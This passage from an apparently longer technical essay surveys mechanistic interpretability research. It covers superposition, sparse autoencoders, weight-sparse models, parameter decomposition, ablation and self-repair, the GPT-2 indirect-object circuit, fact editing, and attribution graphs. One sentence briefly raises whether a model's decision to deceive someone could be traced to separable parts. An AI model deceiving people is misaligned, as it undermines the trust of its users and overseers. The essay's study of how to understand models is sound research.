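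Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. The error from treating the parts separately depends on how strongly they interact. Suppose two rooms differ by 10 degrees, and each room's temperature moves towards the other's by 1% of the difference every hour. If you ignore the second room, your estimate of the first will be off by 0.1 degrees after an hour and by about 1.9 degrees after a day. In a neural network, layers take the place of hours, so the effect of a small interaction can build up over many layers.

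In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon wrote that a reductionist in principle may also be "a pragmatic holist", because it can be hard to work out the properties of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction. He thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable but that many natural ones are, because evolution builds complex things out of simpler things that are already stable. This reason doesn't apply well to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't have to finish one part before starting the next.

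Weak connections may not be enough either. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that in a nonlinear system, small differences can have large effects. If each room has a thermostat, a leak of 0.1 degrees may switch on a heater. A ReLU has a similar threshold, and a large network has many ReLUs.

### Distributed representation and superposition

In a distributed representation, many neurons code each feature, and each neuron helps code many features. For example, two neurons might code two features of a question. "About astronomy" adds 0.6 to the first neuron's activation and 0.8 to the second's, while "asks for a letter" adds 0.8 to the first and −0.6 to the second. Each neuron responds to both features, so each is hard to interpret alone. But 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second is exactly 1 if the question is about astronomy and 0 if it isn't, whether or not it asks for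 a letter. The features are therefore perfectly separable, but the parts to study are weighted sums of neurons rather than individual neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in both brains and artificial networks. Attention heads also mix functions, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

Superposition is a more serious obstacle, because when features outnumber dimensions, no change of axes can separate them completely. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, using directions $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the stored vector is $h=x_1W_1+x_2W_2+x_3W_3$. A later neuron can read the first feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with $W_1$. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, the result is

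$$W_1\cdot h = x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

Each active feature therefore adds −1/2 to the readout of each of the others. The readouts then go through a ReLU.

| Features active at strength 1 | Three readouts before the ReLU | Three readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

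With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the readout is perfect. With two, the network detects the right features at half their strength. If the second feature has a strength of 0.3, its readout is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the network's state is the same as if none were active, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. Someone who had studied the features one at a time would have predicted readouts of 1, 1 and 1.

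How often this matters depends on sparsity, or how rarely each feature is active. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on about one input in 3,400, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. A feature-by-feature forecast can do very well on ordinary text and still fail on an unusual prompt that combines features that rarely occur together.

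Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list, with a ReLU at the end. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When every feature was always active, the network represented only the two most important.
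- When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, in a pentagon.

Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions, because interference then always costs more than the extra feature is worth.

A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. If $k$ features are active at full strength, the interference on the readout of any other feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/1000}$. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and a detector counts a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. With 20 active features, the interference is about 0.14, and the detector wrongly counts only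 about two absent features as present. The number of false detections rises to about 2,300 when 500 features are active, because the interference is then about 0.71.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. The amount of superposition also depends on training. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the amount in small models varied with weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights.

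### Measuring modularity

Researchers can check how nearly decomposable a trained network is by looking for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They can treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and use an algorithm to divide it into groups. The n-cut measures how well the division works by adding up the share of each group's total link strength that goes to other groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses 12 groups, so its n-cut would be 0 if the groups were completely separate and 1.2 if a tenth of each group's link strength went outside it.

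A low n-cut may only mean that the network has few strong weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) therefore compares each network with 320 copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. The networks were small image classifiers with many of their weights pruned. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, only one had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and five were less modular than all of theirs.

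A network can also be more modular than a shuffled copy of itself and still not be modular enough to support good predictions. In Simon's building, the prediction error depends on how much heat gets through the wall, not on whether a random arrangement of walls would let through more. Even where training had made the networks more modular, they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

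The n-cut can also miss parts that exist. In the astronomy example, both neurons have strong links to whatever uses either feature, so the graph looks completely entangled even though the two features don't interfere. The measure also counts a strong link even if no signal passes through it on most inputs. A high n-cut is good evidence that *neurons* don't fall into separate groups, but features or other units still might.

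Information theory offers a more direct measure of what the whole carries beyond its parts. If two inputs are independent fair coin tosses, neither alone provides any information about their exclusive-or, but together they determine it, providing one bit. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, looked for this kind of information in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks where training changes only the weights that turn the neurons' states into an output. The task was to forecast six chaotic systems, and the networks' wiring followed a map of connections among 100 regions of the human brain.

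If $\hat y_t$ is the network's forecast at time $t$, $r^j_t$ is the state of neuron $j$, and $I$ is the information that one quantity provides about another, the measure is

$$\psi=I(\hat y_t;\hat y_{t+1})-\sum_j I(r^j_t;\hat y_{t+1})$$

The first term measures how much information the current forecast gives about the next one. The second adds up the information each neuron gives by itself. A positive $\psi$ means that the whole carries information that no single neuron does. A negative $\psi$ is inconclusive because the sum counts information shared between neurons more than once. If the forecast and each of 100 neurons carried the same single bit, $\psi$ would be 1 − 100 = −99.

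Tolle and colleagues evolved ten populations of 100 networks over 3,000 generations. Selecting for accurate forecasts raised $\psi$, and selecting for a high $\psi$ made forecasts more accurate. They also sampled 4,000 networks with random settings. In the typical environment, more than 80% of forecasts with a positive $\psi$ succeeded, and in four of the six environments, forecasts without a positive $\psi$ usually failed.

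This counts against explaining such a network one neuron at a time. It doesn't show that all the neurons together leave anything unexplained, because the forecast is a weighted sum of their states. Tolle and colleagues consider their measure compatible with reductionism. Their networks are also very different from language models, and dividing them into units other than single neurons might give another result.

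### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover features from superposition. To see how much an autoencoder misses, they replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the model. They measure the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token.

Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test in which a dictionary of 16 million directions was inserted into GPT-4, replacing the activations at a single layer. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Most of the compute in a long training run goes into small improvements, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. But even with only one layer replaced, someone who forecasts GPT-4's behaviour from the dictionary alone is forecasting the behaviour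 of a weaker model.

In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, an autoencoder's reconstructions cut performance by 10% when it was trained on data for the specific task and by 40% when it was trained on general text. Training on task data requires knowing the task in advance, but people most need to predict a model's behaviour on tasks they haven't anticipated.

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict much of the dictionary's error, both its size and its direction, from the original activations. The dictionary therefore misses something systematic, whereas much of a random error might cancel out. Researchers can add an "error node" to a circuit diagram so that its values match the original network's, but the node contains everything they haven't explained.

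A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to split a general feature into narrower ones. In the extreme, it could have one entry for every input in its training data, which would let it reconstruct those inputs perfectly but would not help anyone predict new ones.

### Training networks to have separable parts

Developers can try to build distinct parts into a network instead of searching for them afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues describe brain-inspired modular training, which assigns each neuron a position in an imaginary space and favours short connections. Another approach, mixture of experts, divides a layer into many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. If there are enough experts and few are active at a time, each might become interpretable. But the experts still write to the same residual stream, so they can interact later even though they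 are separate within a layer. Many other attempts to make activations interpretable have produced less capable models, and superposition has still returned.

Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

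The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. The parts are also fairly isolated, since the two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a model's mistakes. This circuit decides whether to close a list of numbers with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 20 tokens averages only 0.1, so the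 model should close one bracket too few. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list gives two in 12, or about 0.17, so the model should close one too many. Both changes caused the predicted mistakes in the full model, and lengthening the list also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had correctly predicted the whole network's behaviour from a few components, on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

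The bracket circuit is less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simple account leaves out 59 components with another 1,217 connections. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

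*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

This shows that a network *can* do simple tasks with separate parts if training forces it to, but ordinary networks may do them differently. To compare the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

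### Decomposing the weights of an ordinary model

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, but the weights determine what the network does with them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore looks for mechanisms among the weights. A mechanism in this sense is a full list of numbers, one for every weight in the model, and all the mechanisms together have to add up to the model's actual weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps this aim, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) attributes its greater practicality partly to its use of rank-one pieces. Such a piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. For example:

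$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece on the right responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. If both inputs are 5, the second piece contributes nothing, so deleting it leaves the output at 20 and 20. A good decomposition lets researchers delete nearly all the pieces on any one input, though which pieces they can delete depends on the input.

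In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces. About 10,000 pieces are in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. They also required that, on any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

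This requirement stops someone from cheating by inventing a separate piece for each training example, making it reproduce the model's output on that example, and declaring all the other pieces unneeded there. It also allows explanations to be added together. If one set of pieces accounts for how the model closes brackets and another for how it chooses pronouns, a model that contains both sets should still do both. An explanation of the whole could then be a resultant of explanations of its parts.

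The decomposition meets this demand only partly:

| Pieces that run on each input | Loss | Share of the original's training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| The needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing the supposedly unneeded pieces accounts for the entire rise in loss from 2.72 to 2.94. Together these pieces matter quite a lot, since without them the model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability. Some of this effect may come from mistakes in deciding which pieces an input needs, and Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could reduce those mistakes.

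Removing unneeded pieces can do much more damage in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most harmful way to remove them, and measured how far the output distribution moved from the original, where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the output was almost unrelated to the original. So the pieces hardly interact in most combinations, but they interact very strongly in a few. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every such attack, because an attacker can add up tiny amounts of noise from many idle pieces. They suggest testing it on the combinations people are likely to try. That test is reasonable for ordinary forecasts, but it guarantees nothing about rare cases.

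Other results suggest that the pieces aren't arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, used nearly all the extra capacity they were given. The pieces also span different parts of the model in a way that makes sense. For example, several attention heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between two pieces stops them all from doing so. Studying those heads one by one would have divided one mechanism into several.

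Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model predictably. They found a piece that is active when the model completes an emoticon, and altered it by hand to make the model write "o". This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They describe the hand edit as a cherry-picked example.

### Hidden parts or no parts

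A network might be hard to take apart because distribution hides parts that have separate jobs, or because it has no such parts. Elhage and colleagues take the first, more hopeful view. They suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating larger, sparser ones in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, the main obstacle to prediction is finding the features. Someone who had found them could forecast the model's behaviour from the few that are active, and could estimate the error from the angles between features. The forecasts would be worst on inputs that activate many features at once.

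Even some researchers who are looking for components lend support to the less hopeful view. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that separate mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models. If they don't exist, every gain in accuracy will require a longer list of components, and no list will ever be complete. Predictions from a short list will keep failing on some inputs, however good the tools become.

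Networks could still be predictable in that case. The random networks that Wu and colleagues analysed have no parts with specific functions, yet statistics calculated from their weights predict their average output. Forecasts based on a model's past behaviour don't depend on such parts either. But a circuit diagram would then be a rough summary, useful for some inputs and misleading for others, with no clear boundary between them.

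If the parts exist, the number that researchers find should level off as they allow for more, and adding up the parts should reproduce the model. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition passes the first test but falls short on the second when they run only the pieces an input is supposed to need. Deleting parts is also an unreliable test, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. The answer may also differ between behaviours. Closing a quotation mark seems to need only a few separate parts, but nobody has yet found out whether the same is true of deciding to deceive someone. The answer may even differ within one small network. In AlgZoo's 16-neuron network, ARC could explain five neurons but not the rest, which are heavily connected.

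## Intervention experiments: removing and changing parts of language models

To find out what a part of a network does, researchers usually remove or change it and see how the output changes, because knowing how the network is divided isn't enough.

### What a removal can show

If a model stops answering "B" to the planet question when someone deletes an attention head, the head affected that answer. The experiment measures the head's causal effect only on the inputs tested, with its output replaced in one particular way and the rest of the model left intact. The head may do something else on other questions, and the individual effects of several such heads may not add up to the model's overall behaviour.

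The value that replaces a head's output matters because the output can carry more than one piece of information. Suppose a head's output to the residual stream indicates that the next token should be a letter and that the letter should be B. Replacing the output with zero removes both pieces of information, while replacing it with its average over many multiple-choice questions removes only the choice of letter, because a letter comes next in all of them. The two ablations therefore measure different things, although both count as removing the head.

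In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the removal method on a system that people had designed and already understood. They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled its transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors mattered for only one of the three games. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. The causal finding is correct and repeatable, but it doesn't help predict how the chip will run a fourth game.

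### When two removals don't add up

Let $\Delta(P)$ be the change in some measure of performance when a researcher removes component $P$, and $\Delta(P,Q)$ the change when she removes both $P$ and $Q$. The interaction between them is

$$I(P,Q)=\Delta(P,Q)-\Delta(P)-\Delta(Q)$$

If the interaction is zero, she can predict the effect of removing both from the effects of removing each.

In the planet question, "B" led "A" by 3.0, and a letter-copying head contributed 2.0 of that lead. Suppose a backup head normally adds nothing but adds 1.9 when the first head is missing. Alternatively, suppose the two heads form a chain, where one finds the letter next to "Mercury" and the other carries it to the end.

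| Heads removed | Lead of "B" with a backup | Lead of "B" with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interaction | −1.9 | +2.0 |

With the backup, removing either head alone has little effect. Adding the two effects gives an expected lead of 2.9 with both heads removed, which would make "B" about 18 times as likely as "A". The actual lead is 1.0, which makes "B" less than three times as likely. With the chain, adding the effects overestimates the damage. Each removal alone lowers the lead by 2.0, so the expected lead after both is −1.0, which would mean a wrong answer. But the second removal has no further effect, so the lead stays at 1.0.

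Testing every pair isn't always enough either. If any one of three attention heads can perform a task alone, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and the effect appears only after removing all three. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has only 144 attention heads but 487,344 possible sets of three.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is also in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a coffee to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name is more likely than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its logit is higher by 3.56 on average.

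A model could do the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps. Their main tool, path patching, is a more selective kind of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, recorded a head's output, and inserted it into the original run along a single route, such as the direct one from that head to the final logits. If the lead of "Mary" fell sharply, the route mattered. After finding the heads that write the answer, they worked backwards to the heads that influence those, and so on until they reached the names in the sentence. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

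| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
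| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested the name movers' role without removing any heads. They multiplied the model's internal representation of a name by the weights that a name mover uses to copy. The same name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This suggests that name movers copy names in general, not just in sentences about shopping.

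The backup heads came as a surprise. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. In the intact model, only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. One of the other four attends more to "John" and copies that name. Studying only the intact model would give little reason to expect this head to help produce "Mary" once the name movers were removed.

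The feedforward blocks interact strongly too. The model still does well if any one of them except the first is removed, but it can't do the task at all if the other eleven are removed together. Wang and colleagues left these blocks in place and didn't try to explain them, so their account covers only what the attention heads contribute.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the right name with these replacements, and $F(M)$ the lead in the full model. The circuit is faithful when $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's lead of 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the lead.

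A circuit can be faithful and still lack important parts. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative heads, the smaller circuit was about as faithful as the whole one. Removing the name movers would cripple this smaller circuit, though it barely affects the model. They therefore also required completeness, which means that for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

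is small. A complete circuit responds to the removal of any combination of its heads as the full model does. So it would predict the interactions between those heads as well as their normal joint performance.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When $K$ was a random subset or a whole class, such as the name movers, the circuit and the model stayed close. But when Wang and colleagues added heads to $K$ one at a time, searching for the widest gap, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The sets of heads found this way came from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition had the same weakness.

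The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too would change the lead. All 26 heads passed, but removing some of them changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails, but they haven't tested this.

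They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's attention heads or feedforward block at a time. For each removal, they compared the direct and total effects on the top answer's logit. The direct effect is the change from losing the removed part's own contribution while everything else is held fixed. The total effect also includes how later layers respond. In the backup example, removing the first head has a direct effect of −2.0 and a total effect of −0.1.

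For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers had lost an input they depend on. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. A second response came from some late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less when the attention heads that supported that answer were removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

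This makes ablation a poor measure of what a component normally does, but prediction may still be possible. The repair was roughly proportional to the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers responded. Someone who knows that a layer has a direct effect of 2.0, and that later layers typically restore 70% of it, can forecast a net loss of about 0.6. But she would first have to measure the repair rate for that layer, and the method fails for early layers, where removals do a lot of damage with almost no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues also removed entire layers, so we can't tell from their results which individual heads compensate for which others.

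### New sentences

If the indirect-object circuit works by dropping repeated names, the model should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, for example that she had a good day, before the part where John gives her something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had used the circuit to predict a real weakness, though they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit.

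Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit by itself on sentences of this kind. They compared the lead of "Mary" in the full model with its lead when only the circuit was working:

| Sentence | Lead in the full model | Lead in the circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
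| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Two extra "Mary"s | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The researchers' verbal explanation and the isolated circuit give different predictions here, and neither matches the full model's behaviour. If the model drops repeated names, it should have no basis for choosing after one extra "Mary". If it drops the most repeated name, it should choose "John" after two. The isolated circuit strongly favours "Mary" in every case. The full model also favours "Mary", but by less each time.

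Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they had isolated it. In the original sentences, only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from later mentions of "Mary". Isolating the circuit cuts all other connections, so these heads can flag only "John", which happens to be the name to avoid. In the full model, they also flag "Mary", and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two names.

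They then searched for new circuits for the new sentences. Both circuits used the same 26 heads, plus ten more connections for each extra "Mary", and reproduced a little over three-quarters of the full model's lead. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does, but nobody could have calculated the model's new leads from the original circuit. The researchers found the missing connections by intervening on the sentences they wanted to explain. They also found that the model does better when "Mary" comes before "John" at the start, apparently because one of the previous-token heads favours whichever name comes first. The original three-step procedure gives no reason for the order to matter.

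### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same indirect-object circuit in the same model and changed only the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads from outside the circuit. Their circuit also includes specific connections between heads, so one can instead cut every other connection. This raised the typical score from around 87% to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Replacing activations with ones from a particular other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the scores, as did ablating heads at every position in the sentence.

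The score also depends on whether researchers average the leads before comparing them or score each prompt and then average the scores. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. The average lead is 2.05 for the model and 2.0 for the circuit, which gives a score of 98%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, with an average of 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. When Miller and colleagues scored each prompt separately, a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit predicts the average lead quite well but is often far off on individual prompts.

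Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that researchers had built from known programs, so the right circuit was certain. In one of them, a connection carries information only about the position of each token. That information is the same for every input, so replacing it with a value from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Once Miller and colleagues had settled this, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered the right circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if researchers also report what the ablation left intact.

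The choice of behaviour also narrows the claim, because a circuit that explains why the model rates "Mary" as more likely than "John" doesn't predict when it will rate another word above both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is 79.7%, compared with 99.3% when Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. Much of the gap probably comes from sentences where the model rates some other word, such as "the", as more likely than either name.

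### Finding a fact and changing it

Interventions can also alter a model permanently. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact that a model states, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, is to edit the layer that stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "the Space Needle". In their example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to about 46%, restoring those layers has recovered half of the lost probability. To change facts, they used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one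 feedforward block.

The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there.

Part of the reason could be that little was left to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those cases the choice of layer explained much less, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task was nearly identical to it, with the same noise in the input and the aim of restoring the right answer.

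Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where information travels on an ordinary run, while an edit succeeds wherever a change can override that information, which may be several layers earlier or later. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Layers may also be the wrong units to study, since Sharkey and colleagues consider them too coarse for dividing up a network. The experiment used short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

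### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even an explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

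Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round". These give the same answers by different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label every neuron with a logical step that fits its activations.

A stricter test is to intervene on the neurons that supposedly represent a step and check that the output changes as the procedure predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two candidate procedures. They found 159 ways to match a procedure to groups of neurons so that every intervention had exactly the predicted effect, with at least one for each procedure. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two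 neurons to five.

Many of these circuits probably differ by only a few connections, and the task has only four basic inputs, so many different explanations can give the same outputs. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling after four tasks. Language models do many things with the same weights, which may reduce the number of explanations further, but nobody can count the circuits in a model of that size.

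Having several explanations doesn't harm prediction as long as they agree. Méloux and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to ask only that an explanation predict behaviour or help to control it. But two explanations that passed all the same tests may give different predictions for a new input or a new edit, and researchers who have found only one of them won't know that they disagree.

### Attribution graphs

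Tracing individual heads gets harder as models grow. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these attended to neither name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used features instead of heads to study their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger commercial model. They replaced its feedforward blocks with a more interpretable substitute and drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer.

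They then tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. One graph showed the route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" that Amodei cited. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". They had correctly predicted how changing a few components would affect a commercial model's output, which is better evidence than the graph alone.

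However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from the successes. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The graphs take the attention patterns of the original run as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another, as the S-inhibition heads did in GPT-2 small. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so using it to predict the answer to another one requires a reason to think that the same features will be active and connected in the same way.

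## Prediction tests: unseen inputs and the behaviour of large models

A few studies directly test whether examining a model's internals improves forecasts of its behaviour. Researchers make one forecast using the internals and another without them, then compare both with what the model does.

### Which rule a model has learned

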